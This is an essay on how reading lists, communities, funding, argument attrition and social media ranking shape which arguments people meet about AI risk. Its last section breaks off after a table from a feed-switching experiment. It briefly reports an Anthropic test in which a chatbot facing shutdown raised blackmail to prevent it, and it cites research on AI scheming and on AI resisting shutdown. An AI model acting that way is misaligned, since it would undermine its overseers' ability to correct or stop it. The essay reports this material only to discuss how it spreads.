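# Correcting for one's own selected information diet about AI risk

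## What an information diet is, and which views on AI risk it can leave out

People who study AI disagree about whether it could cause human extinction or something comparably permanent, and they have written more on the question than any one person can read. An *information diet* is the set of sources and arguments a person encounters on a subject. Colleagues, teachers, editors and the engineers who design social media feeds choose much of it, usually without the reader noticing. Correcting for this selection means finding out how it happened and adjusting one's confidence accordingly. This applies both to people who fear an AI catastrophe and to people who think that fear is misplaced.

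Two people who read with equal care might have learned about AI risk from different sources. One took a course on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The other went to machine-learning conferences.

The course reader probably came through BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work. On the page for its *Technical AI Safety* course, BlueDot describes its courses as the field's main entry point. Most people start with BlueDot's *AGI Strategy*, named for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. A Montréal group is teaching that curriculum in November and December 2026, and AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* lists many of the core readings, including Holden Karnofsky's "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" and Ajeya Cotra's "Why alignment could be hard with modern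 deep learning". BlueDot devotes part of the course to objections, but the critics on the Montréal list, such as Tom Davidson and Richard Ngo, are disputing one particular plan for getting through the arrival of AGI. The list does not name Emily Bender, a linguist who denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, or Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect institutions to set the pace of change. Someone who read only the listed texts could learn in detail how AI might escape control without encountering these three critics.

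The conference reader has a different gap. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, using a mailing list made up mostly of authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these experts, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. This is the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final aims. Much of the case for catastrophic risk depends on it. (The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the concept, but that is the share who claimed to know it fairly well or well.) Safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with the harder machine-learning concepts on the questionnaire, but there were only about ten of them, mostly from the fellowship that supported the survey.

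Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Respondents who didn't know the term may still have met the idea, since 51% of all respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives toward self-preservation and control. The conference reader of late 2026 may have heard more than Field's respondents had. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

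### Filters, pass rates and total evidence

A *filter* is any process that makes some arguments more likely than others to reach a person. Its *pass rate* is the share of arguments of a given kind that it lets through. Suppose writers have produced 50 arguments that advanced AI is very dangerous and 50 that it is not, and a newsletter editor includes 40 of the first kind and 10 of the second. The pass rates are 80% and 20%, so subscribers see four arguments for danger for every one against, even though writers produced equal numbers of each. The editor may have honestly picked whatever seemed best argued.

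The *requirement of total evidence* is the philosophical principle that a belief should rest on everything one knows, including how one came to know it. A subscriber who learns about the editor's habits therefore has to weigh them along with the arguments.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, describes someone who believes in the Paleo diet and trusts a circle of peers because they believe in it too. Their unanimity is then little evidence for the diet, even if each of them reached the belief independently, because the way the believer chose them guaranteed it. The same holds for someone who follows twenty researchers because those researchers are worried about AI, or because they scoff at the worry. The researchers' agreement is still some evidence if they were not chosen for it. If they were, how much to discount it depends on how much more likely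 the person was to follow researchers who held the view than researchers who did not.

*P(doom)*, the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, is the number an information diet is most likely to distort. Here, *concerned* describes people with a substantial p(doom) and *skeptical* describes people with a very low one, and neither word is meant as a judgment. Other writers use p(doom) more loosely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Scribner reports estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and adds that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, gives no number but thinks such an outcome is much less likely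 than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton calls all such estimates gut feeling. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a percentage lends scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it.

Estimates of AI risk are loose, and they vary with the group that gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the median attendee put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment between 40% and 60%. AI researchers asked a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Part of the gap is probably because the attendees had chosen to come, but the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from what each group had read.

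### Missing voices and discredited voices

Arguments can fail to reach a person in two ways, and Nguyen's main claim is that each needs a different remedy. An *epistemic bubble* is a setting where relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. For example, people choose friends they like, then rely on those friends for news. Nguyen imagines a network made up only of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. They would hear promptly about new opera but might miss their country's slide into fascism, because of gaps in what the network as a whole covers rather than a fault in any one professor.

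An *echo chamber* is a setting in which insiders actively discredit outsiders, so that members hear outside views but distrust them. Disagreement can even reinforce the group's beliefs. If a leader predicts that outsiders will deny those beliefs out of malice, every denial members hear confirms the prediction and raises the leader's standing.

Exposure to the missing arguments can therefore burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. Nguyen argues that leaving an echo chamber may take something close to restarting one's whole system of beliefs, because the group has shaped whom its members trust. Nguyen adds that a community can practice both kinds of exclusion to varying degrees.

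Nguyen built this account partly on a study of American conservative talk radio, so applying it to AI risk extends it from politics to a new subject. Both failures are easy to find in the AI debate. On omission, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI. If so, someone who gets most of their news from the left could hear little about the larger claims made for the technology, even though no one had warned them against those claims.

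Discrediting is just as easy to find. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 divided people worried about AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". It also cites the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace optimism about AGI to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025), a skeptic, describes attending AI-risk events where believers treated doubt as a failure of imagination, ignorance of the latest developments or even a lack of empathy. In a milder case, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, attributes the popularity of an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor mainly to people wishing it were true. The blogger admits to the same wish but then answers the essay point by point, which someone inside a full echo chamber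 would not bother to do. These are all remarks by individuals, so they do not measure how much the members of any camp distrust outsiders.

Field's survey included a small test of whether reading about AI risk changes people's views. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage and rated the statements again. They were randomly assigned either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a magazine article on AI that left out existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterward, but too little for Field to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, which took less than five minutes, so the result is weak evidence that exposure doesn't change minds. It is still some evidence against the idea that most skeptics simply haven't heard the argument.

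### Five positions a reader could miss

**High risk from misaligned AI.** A misaligned system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. Concerned researchers argue that a sufficiently capable one would evade oversight and resist being shut down. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes that avoiding extinction requires every relevant company and government to halt the AI race.

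**Skepticism that AI will be transformative or agent-like.** Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since researchers coined it for a grant proposal in the 1950s, and that it lumps together unrelated technologies. Other skeptics accept the category but doubt that AI will act as an agent. Field found a cluster of experts who expect future AIs to be tools that have no goals of their own and that people can always switch off. Fisher and Severini point out that people tend to overlook the question of whether AI will transform society, which comes before the question of whether the transformation will be good or bad. In 2023, hundreds of experts and public figures signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Within two weeks, the UN Secretary-General described it as a warning from "scientists and experts" and did not mention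 the experts who doubted its premise.

Some skeptical claims also go out of date faster than others. Salvaggio's October 2025 description of the technology as fragile and far from outsmarting humanity depends on what systems can do, which changes from month to month. Bender's objection to the category does not depend on capabilities in the same way.

**Priority for present harms.** Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, locate the problems in today's systems, the companies behind them and governments increasingly in thrall to those companies. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes such harms from chatbots, including users' loss of skills, environmental damage and economic costs that fall on marginalized people. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats talk of AGI's transformative effects as central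 to the industry's pitch to investors. A person can accept all of this and still have a high p(doom), because the disagreement is over which problem deserves attention first.

One view an information diet can leave out is that **AI will transform society, but at the pace of institutions**. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an early version in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organizational change will limit how fast society transforms. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs will still have to go through clinical trials that take years, so the useful question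 is how to make testing faster. On risk, they want a broad set of defenses and call society's resilience the most neglected of them.

One view is that faster AI development is safer, because a careful developer who slows down lets a careless one take the lead. An anonymous respondent to Field's survey voiced the worry behind this argument, complaining that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions on AI while enemy nations were already overtaking it. Readers concerned about AI risk often encounter this view only in rebuttals.

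Reading two opponents does not guarantee coverage of all five views. Kapoor and colleagues observe that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics share the assumption that sufficiently advanced AI would sweep aside institutional obstacles. A person could follow both sides of that dispute for years and never encounter the case against the assumption. Morris (2026), in *VET*, divides public narratives differently, into AI Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy. At least three of those labels are judgments of the people they describe, and few people would describe their own view as "Denial".

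### How an argument reaches a reader

Before any of these positions reaches a reader, someone has to write it down, which takes time and often requires a salary. Members of a community then share the text or ignore it. A social media feed ranks it against that day's other posts. A teacher may put it on a reading list, or a chatbot may mention it when a user asks what to read. Finally, people discuss some parts of it more than others.

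Hubinger's warning went through several of these steps within days. Hubinger posted it on X in early September 2026, and by September 10 other researchers had backed it and the news site Semafor had reported on their support. The following week Shendruk quoted it to newsletter subscribers, some of whom will have read the claim and the rebuttal in one sitting. Hubinger had written "within the next decade", but Shendruk paraphrased the warning as AI destroying humanity by 2030. A separate essay by Hubinger, "Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem", is on the Montréal reading list, and a group of 10 to 12 people will discuss it with a facilitator.

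Small preferences compound when arguments pass through several stages before reaching a reader. Suppose that circulation, ranking, listing and discussion each let through 80% of the arguments for one view and 60% of the arguments for another. If the four stages work independently, about 41% of the arguments for the first view reach the reader, compared with about 13% for the second. That is a ratio of roughly three to one, although each stage favors the first view by only four to three.

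## How community membership selects the arguments a person meets

Working out a good argument can take years, and people rarely spend years on a question they consider silly. In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that this had skewed the debate about AI risk before most readers joined it. Sempere wrote that a small but intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about AGI, while no community had spent the same effort looking for arguments against.

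### Who has had time to argue

Sempere, whose own p(doom) was about 10%, was criticizing people who put it at 70% or 80% and above.

Members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, compared the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Many more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so a fair-minded newcomer will find that the defenders have an answer to every common objection and that most objectors have never heard it. This would happen whether or not Christianity were true. Similarly, someone whose first reaction to AI risk is that it is nonsense will probably work on something else. If asked to justify that reaction on the spot, they may offer a poor argument that researchers worried about AI risk can easily answer, and nobody finds out what the argument would have looked like after several years of work.

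As a counterexample, the same discussion noted that defenders of evolution used to keep similar collections of answers to creationists, and evolution is true. The better-staffed side can be right, so the imbalance weakens only the inference from "our side wins the arguments" to "our side is correct".

The community Sempere had in mind grew up largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to David Krueger, an AI professor quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, most academics regarded MIRI's concerns as very fringe until quite recently. Believers set up their own web forums, career advice, forecasting projects and prize competitions. In 2022 a fund tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave large sums to this network, then dissolved when FTX went bankrupt. A student could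 go from a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to a job at an AI company and get most of the arguments about AI risk from the same few places.

Other donors have continued to fund the network. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. AlgorithmWatch (2025), a critic of the community's long-term focus, counts $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research. Much of this money presumably pays for technical work and training, so the totals exaggerate the gap in arguments about whether a catastrophe is likely.

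Technical research can also tilt the debate, because it supplies the evidence that the arguments cite. Transformer quotes a paper on "scheming", which means an AI system covertly pursuing its own aims. The paper warns that a small, tight-knit set of authors wrote most of the studies claiming to find scheming, and that people who already fear rogue AI may over-interpret what they see. It compares them to researchers who convinced themselves half a century ago that apes were using language. The paper still treats scheming as a serious risk and calls for more rigorous experiments.

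### Can a reader simply look up the missing arguments?

The longest reply to Sempere came from someone who worked on research communications at MIRI. This commenter wrote that every widespread claim is subject to some selection, but that this seldom leaves anyone helpless. People have argued about AI risk for decades, and both sides have plenty of advocates. A reader who suspects that something is missing can spend a few more minutes searching for it.

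That advice is easier to follow now than it was in 2023. Two relevant works are easy to find. In the journal article *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explain at length why they expect institutions to slow AI's effects.

But a reader cannot find unwritten arguments by searching, and those were Sempere's main concern. The commenter argued that even if people had put ten times as much effort into finding reasons to worry as into finding reasons to relax, the difference would matter less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, because few good ones would be left to find. This is difficult to test, but Narayanan and Kapoor's position provides a small check. They published its first full version in 2025, two years after the exchange. If it is a good argument, the search for reasons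 to relax was less complete in 2023 than the commenter thought.

The two also disagreed about incentives. Sempere pointed out that MIRI paid the commenter to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to say that MIRI was wrong. The commenter pointed to their own published list of reasons to worry less about AGI. Another participant replied that this was a single post against a much larger body of writing that stressed the danger.

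On the commenter's account, though, MIRI's history doesn't fit the idea that it was paid to worry. It began as an attempt to bring about AGI as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky became alarmed after looking harder at the assumption that AGI would turn out well. Its first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, withdrew after deciding MIRI had become too gloomy. The commenter also argued that the most important pressure is toward denying the danger, because machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on existential risk, outsiders naturally defer to them, and their income and standing among colleagues give them reasons to say their field is not dangerous.

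This last point helps a skeptical reader as much as a concerned one. Someone who discounts MIRI's essays because of who wrote them has the same reason to discount a computer scientist's dismissal of AI risk. But Sempere's point still holds, because thousands of researchers who find the topic faintly embarrassing may produce many brief dismissals and few careful arguments. The commenter nearly said so, granting that the skeptical side's effort had been shallower, the sort that wins an argument around the office water cooler.

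The commenter also objected that a suspicious reader can dismiss a high p(doom) whatever mix of arguments a worried person offers. If the person offers many arguments for doom and few for hope, the reader suspects them of hiding the hopeful ones. If they offer equal numbers, the reader decides that they can't think doom is likely.

Sempere replied that the problem did not depend on anyone hiding anything. Medieval theologians produced many proofs of God's existence without conspiring to suppress disproofs. Sempere added that experimental results, mathematical proofs, very compelling arguments and direct observation of AI progress would still be persuasive, but weak or fuzzy arguments would count for much less. This standard avoids the trap as long as the reader decides which arguments are fuzzy without considering their conclusions. A reader who finds every argument for danger fuzzy and every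 argument for safety crisp has fallen back into the trap.

### Arguments that people keep to themselves

Some safety researchers say that the best arguments for a high p(doom), or for the early arrival of dangerous AI, never reach the public. The most convincing way to show that someone could soon build such a system might be to explain how, and someone who feared the result would not publish that explanation. On this view, published arguments understate the danger, and people who base their estimates on them should allow for that.

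An outsider cannot check a researcher's claim that there are good secret arguments for concern about AI risk. The researcher could be just as sincere if the arguments were bad, and an argument that no critic has seen is untested. A reader who has other reasons to trust the researcher's judgment might become slightly more concerned, but it would be a mistake to treat the unseen argument as though one had read it and found it sound.

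The testimony about AI companies is firmer. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. In another account in the same article, a former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI will be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Such a review would mostly hold back reasons for concern, but it could also hold back results showing that a product is less capable than advertised, which skeptics would want to see.

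Companies allow some talk of danger. Transformer accuses some company leaders of using warnings that AI could be catastrophic to present themselves as the people who will build it safely. Someone who follows only what the companies publish may therefore hear a lot about danger in general and less about the specific problems staff have found.

### Does industry money now pay for the other side?

Sempere wrote before the AI industry began spending heavily on politics. By late 2026, opponents of strict regulation had far more money than MIRI ever did, so the imbalance might seem to have reversed.

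Super PACs are groups that may spend unlimited sums on American campaigns. In the 2026 midterms, those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two opposed networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

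The industry was therefore paying for both sides. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Very little of this money paid for arguments about extinction. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes spending to support or attack candidates, including $50.7 million in the primaries, amid public anger over data centers and threats to jobs. However, Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections, so some of that may go toward arguing for regulation.

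Andreessen's firm has published something closer to a researched rebuttal. Fortune (2026) reported in May that David George, a partner there, wrote a detailed essay calling the idea of an "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy". But George was writing about employment, so a reader could accept all of it and still have no answer to the argument that a misaligned system might resist being shut down.

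Both sides also pay for publicity. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes likely paid posts promoting attacks on "AI doomers", among other things. The charity Founders Pledge funds polling and press work in support of AI safety in Britain.

A skeptical reader in 2026 can find many others who share that view, some of them well paid. Universities employ several of the most careful critics, so Sempere's remark about the missing institute is less apt than it was. But none of the industry money described here seems to have funded a years-long search for the best reasons to think that AI will not cause a catastrophe.

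### People who stop listening

Even if both sides had written equally good arguments and everyone could find them, people would still choose how long to keep listening. The economist Philip Trammell described how this affects a debate in an essay that Noosphere89 (2025) reposted as *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

Trammell imagines someone hearing a first argument for an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money. How convincing the argument seems depends partly on its actual strength and partly on chance. If it seems too weak, they leave. Otherwise, they raise their remaining objections and hear a second round of arguments, and so on. After several rounds, nearly everyone still listening found each earlier round convincing.

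Suppose the case for a claim has five steps, a person must accept all five to accept the claim, and each step persuades 70% of those who hear it. If people leave when a step fails to persuade them, then of 1,000 who start, 300 leave after the first step and 210 after the second. About 240 hear the fifth step, and 168 accept it. A survey of those who heard the whole case would show 70% agreement. But if all 1,000 had heard every step, the same 168 people, or 17%, would have accepted the claim.

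| | Each step persuades 70% | Each step persuades 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of starters who hear the fifth step | 24% | 41% |
| Agreement among those who hear it | 70% | 80% |
| Agreement if everyone had to hear all five | 17% | 33% |

Believers in this situation have good reason to feel secure, because most people who know the whole argument agree with them, while the skeptics left at five different points and can't agree on what is wrong with it. Each skeptic rejects a step that 70% of the people who heard it accepted. Sempere recalled some enthusiasts saying that every newcomer has a personal reason for rejecting the case and that one has to persuade each of them individually. A sound argument that people keep misunderstanding would produce that pattern, but so would a chain of plausible steps that most people reject somewhere.

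Agreement among the people who stayed is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the argument for a claim has five steps, and each step persuades 80% of the people who hear it if the claim is true and 70% if it is false. If someone who already accepted the first four steps accepts the last one, that favors the claim being true by only 8 to 7. If someone picked at random hears all five steps and accepts them all, that favors it by about 2 to 1.

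A poor opening argument makes the problem worse. In a comment that Noosphere89 quotes, 1a3orn compares the effect to email scams whose absurd first message drives away anyone likely to cause trouble later. If the first of five steps persuades only 10% of the people who hear it and each of the others persuades 90%, then 90% of those who reach the last step accept it, although fewer than 7% of a random group would accept all five. A community with an off-putting first argument will hear fewer objections to its later ones, even if nobody plans it.

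Raemon, another LessWrong writer, objected that the quality of the disagreement matters as well as the amount. Over about four years, Raemon read critics' replies to the case for AI risk, including the economist Robin Hanson's, and became more worried because they didn't seem to address the main points. Noosphere89 accepted this as evidence but thought its weight was limited. Another reason for caution is that someone who left at the second step will write about that step, which will look to a believer who has heard all five like a failure to address the main points. Poor replies are stronger evidence for the case when the critics have demonstrably read all of it.

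### How much depends on the assumptions

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that a person who accepts one step is no more likely than anyone else to accept the next. This is rarely true of real audiences, because some people are receptive to the whole line of thought and others dislike all of it.

Suppose instead that half the audience has a 90% chance of accepting each step and the other half has a 50% chance. The average chance of accepting the first step is still 70%, but 31% of a random group would now accept all five steps, up from 17%, and agreement among those who hear the last step rises from 70% to 87%. In the extreme case, where 70% of people accept every step and the rest accept none, everyone who hears the last step accepts it, and 70% of a random group would accept all five.

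Correlated reactions thus make the people who stay look more united and also bring a random group closer to their view. How strongly this supports their view depends on why some people are more receptive. Their agreement deserves some weight if they are better at judging technical arguments, and less if they enjoy science fiction or have friends in the movement, even though the percentages are the same in both cases.

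Trammell's worry also has most force when the case is a chain. Many concerned researchers say that it is not one, because AI could cause a catastrophe in several separate ways and a person who rejects one should still worry about the others. Sempere suspected that the case was more chain-like than they allow. If those researchers are right, leaving early misleads the skeptics instead, since many of them would have changed their minds by staying. For example, if there are five separate arguments, any one of which would be enough, and each persuades 20% of hearers, then 67% of a random group would be persuaded after hearing all five. If everyone who rejects the first argument leaves, only 20% are persuaded.

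Skeptical communities lose members in the same way. A machine-learning researcher who comes to fear AI may move to a safety organization. The remaining colleagues then agree with each other a little more, even if none of them has heard a new argument.

The people who stay also disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) summarizes interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewers met more opposition to such standard views than they had expected. With only 17 interviews, the extent of disagreement across the field is uncertain. Still, a newcomer who hears one tidy case for AI risk may not be hearing how much the people who make it disagree.

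### What the co-authorship data show

No study has followed people through the arguments and recorded where they left. Two measure something nearby.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They describe safety researchers as focusing on highly capable systems, deception and existential risk, and ethics researchers as focusing on present harms such as biased systems. From 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 that belonged to one field or both, using lists of keywords and then a language model to check the matches. They linked coauthors and found that 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same field. If people had paired up regardless of field, the share would have been about half.

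The division is probably less sharp than that figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller labeled authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. Links within a field made up 73.5% of the links involving safety researchers and 68.2% of those involving ethics researchers. These two percentages are exactly consistent with the overall 83.1% if every link joins people counted as either safety or ethics. Authors who used keywords from both fields therefore seem to have been either left out of the calculation or assigned to one field.

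The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The abstract misreports this as 5% of papers providing more than 85% of the connections between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so almost all of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors and would exist even without a divide between safety and ethics.

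Another of their results is better evidence of separation. Co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, which is a real but moderate gap.

Co-authorship is also a poor guide to what people read, since a safety researcher may read ethics papers every week and never write one. The data leave out preprints and forum posts, where much safety research first appears, and they don't separate people with a high p(doom) from people with a low one. They only make it plausible that a new researcher in either field will mostly work with people from that field, and so have fewer chances to hear a colleague explain the other field's priorities.

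### What familiarity can and can't explain

Field surveyed people more directly about what they had come across. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Field acknowledges that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. If so, the survey missed some of the less interested experts, whose answers mattered most.

Familiarity fell as the safety concepts became more specialized. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem (the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests) or knew only its name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 63% for instrumental convergence, and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

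People leaving at successive steps would produce a slope like this, but so would ordinary specialization. The same respondents all knew what machine-learning algorithms were, but more than 40% knew at most the name of empirical risk minimization or of Markov random fields, which are more advanced ideas from their own discipline. Specialization explains that gap more plausibly than people hearing the arguments for those ideas and leaving.

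Familiarity correlated only weakly with concern. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for about 5% of the variation in how far respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Some comparisons show larger gaps. Of the roughly 25 respondents who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The sample's ten or so safety researchers, who rejected that statement far more firmly than anyone else, may well have made up much of that small group.

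If skepticism comes from not knowing the research, as Field suggests, explaining the concepts should raise concern. But worry may lead people to the research instead, or working or having friends in the field could make people both familiar with the concepts and worried. Trammell's model offers another explanation. Some respondents may have found an early argument weak and stopped reading, which would leave them unfamiliar with the later concepts and unconcerned. Explaining those concepts to them might not raise their concern.

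To separate these explanations, a researcher has to assign readings at random, as Field did in the small reading experiment. Field handed out three quite different warnings. Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, summarized the fear that AI systems will not share human aims. The computer scientist Bill Joy warned mostly about technologies other than AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a vivid near-future scenario. Respondents liked Russell's text best, but none of the three clearly changed opinions.

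Field takes the result as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews. The experiment was too small to establish that, because each text had only around 22 readers, enough to detect only a large effect. A single short passage is also more like one step of an argument than the whole argument, and it may not have been the step that many respondents doubted. A proper test of Trammell's model would pay a random sample of people to hear the entire case and ask them after each step whether they would otherwise have stopped there.

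## How recommendation feeds and paid promotion select arguments

What people see next on a social media feed depends partly on where they stop and what they click, whereas an essay on AI risk stays the same even if a reader gets bored and quits. Companies and campaign groups have also begun paying to get their messages about AI into those feeds.

### How a feed chooses posts

X was the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in detail. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version from the finished feed back to its inputs. When someone opens the "For You" feed, X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows, and X finds the rest through models of users' interests. Another model estimates how likely the person is to like, repost, reply to or otherwise engage with each post. X scores each post by multiplying these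 probabilities by weights and adding the results. Filters remove posts that are over 48 hours old or the person has already seen. X then mixes the highest-scoring posts with advertisements and suggestions, and the person's reactions inform later predictions.

A view about AI risk could gain or lose exposure at any of these stages. Someone who follows ten worried researchers starts with their posts, and the models of shared interests will probably add posts from similar people. The same applies to someone who follows ten people who dismiss the risk. The 48-hour limit favors views tied to news. A resignation at an AI company or an embarrassing product failure prompts fresh posts, but people seldom have a new reason to post the argument that institutions will slow AI's effects.

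Scoring favors posts that provoke a response. In X's 2023 documentation, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose a reader has a 5% chance of liking a careful post about AI risk and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. For a post calling the other side fools, the chances are 3% for a like and 1% for a reply. If a like is worth 100 points, the careful post scores 10.4 and the insult scores 30. By default, the 2025 code cuts the score of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow by 25%, but even with that cut the insult would score more than twice as much as the careful post. Replies that call the post nonsense also count, and people on either side can write the insult.

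This is only an illustration, because X withholds the current weights. The 2025 release sets all 30 to zero, and X stores the real values elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 gaps of this kind. For instance, X can filter out posts that its language model, Grok, labels as violent, but the release doesn't define "violent". Outsiders therefore can't check whether the filter catches warnings that AI could kill everyone. In documentation for its 2026 code, X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb and now relies mainly on a Grok-based model, which leaves outsiders even less to inspect.

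Money can also affect ranking. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone can buy, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers, but the model still receives each author's checkmark status and could use it to raise or lower a score.

One creator's experience suggests how much a title can affect a video's audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a talk by Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. One video covered a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of using blackmail to prevent it. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. This is Spartz's own account, and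 other things may have helped.

Details that weaken a claim are easily lost as it spreads. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes how Anthropic's blackmail research was retold. Headlines and short videos repeated that some models chose blackmail in 96% of runs. They tended to leave out that the researchers had deliberately removed nearly every acceptable alternative, that the rate was zero when the model faced neither a shutdown nor a conflict of goals, and that Anthropic had never seen such behavior in real use.

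### Switching the algorithm on and off

The best evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from American politics. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 active US users of X to stay on one type of feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. They randomly assigned each user to the "For You" feed or to a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

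About a quarter of the participants (1,206 people) had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and the other 3,759 had been using the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on in the first group and switching it off in the second. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who stayed on their original feed.

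| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

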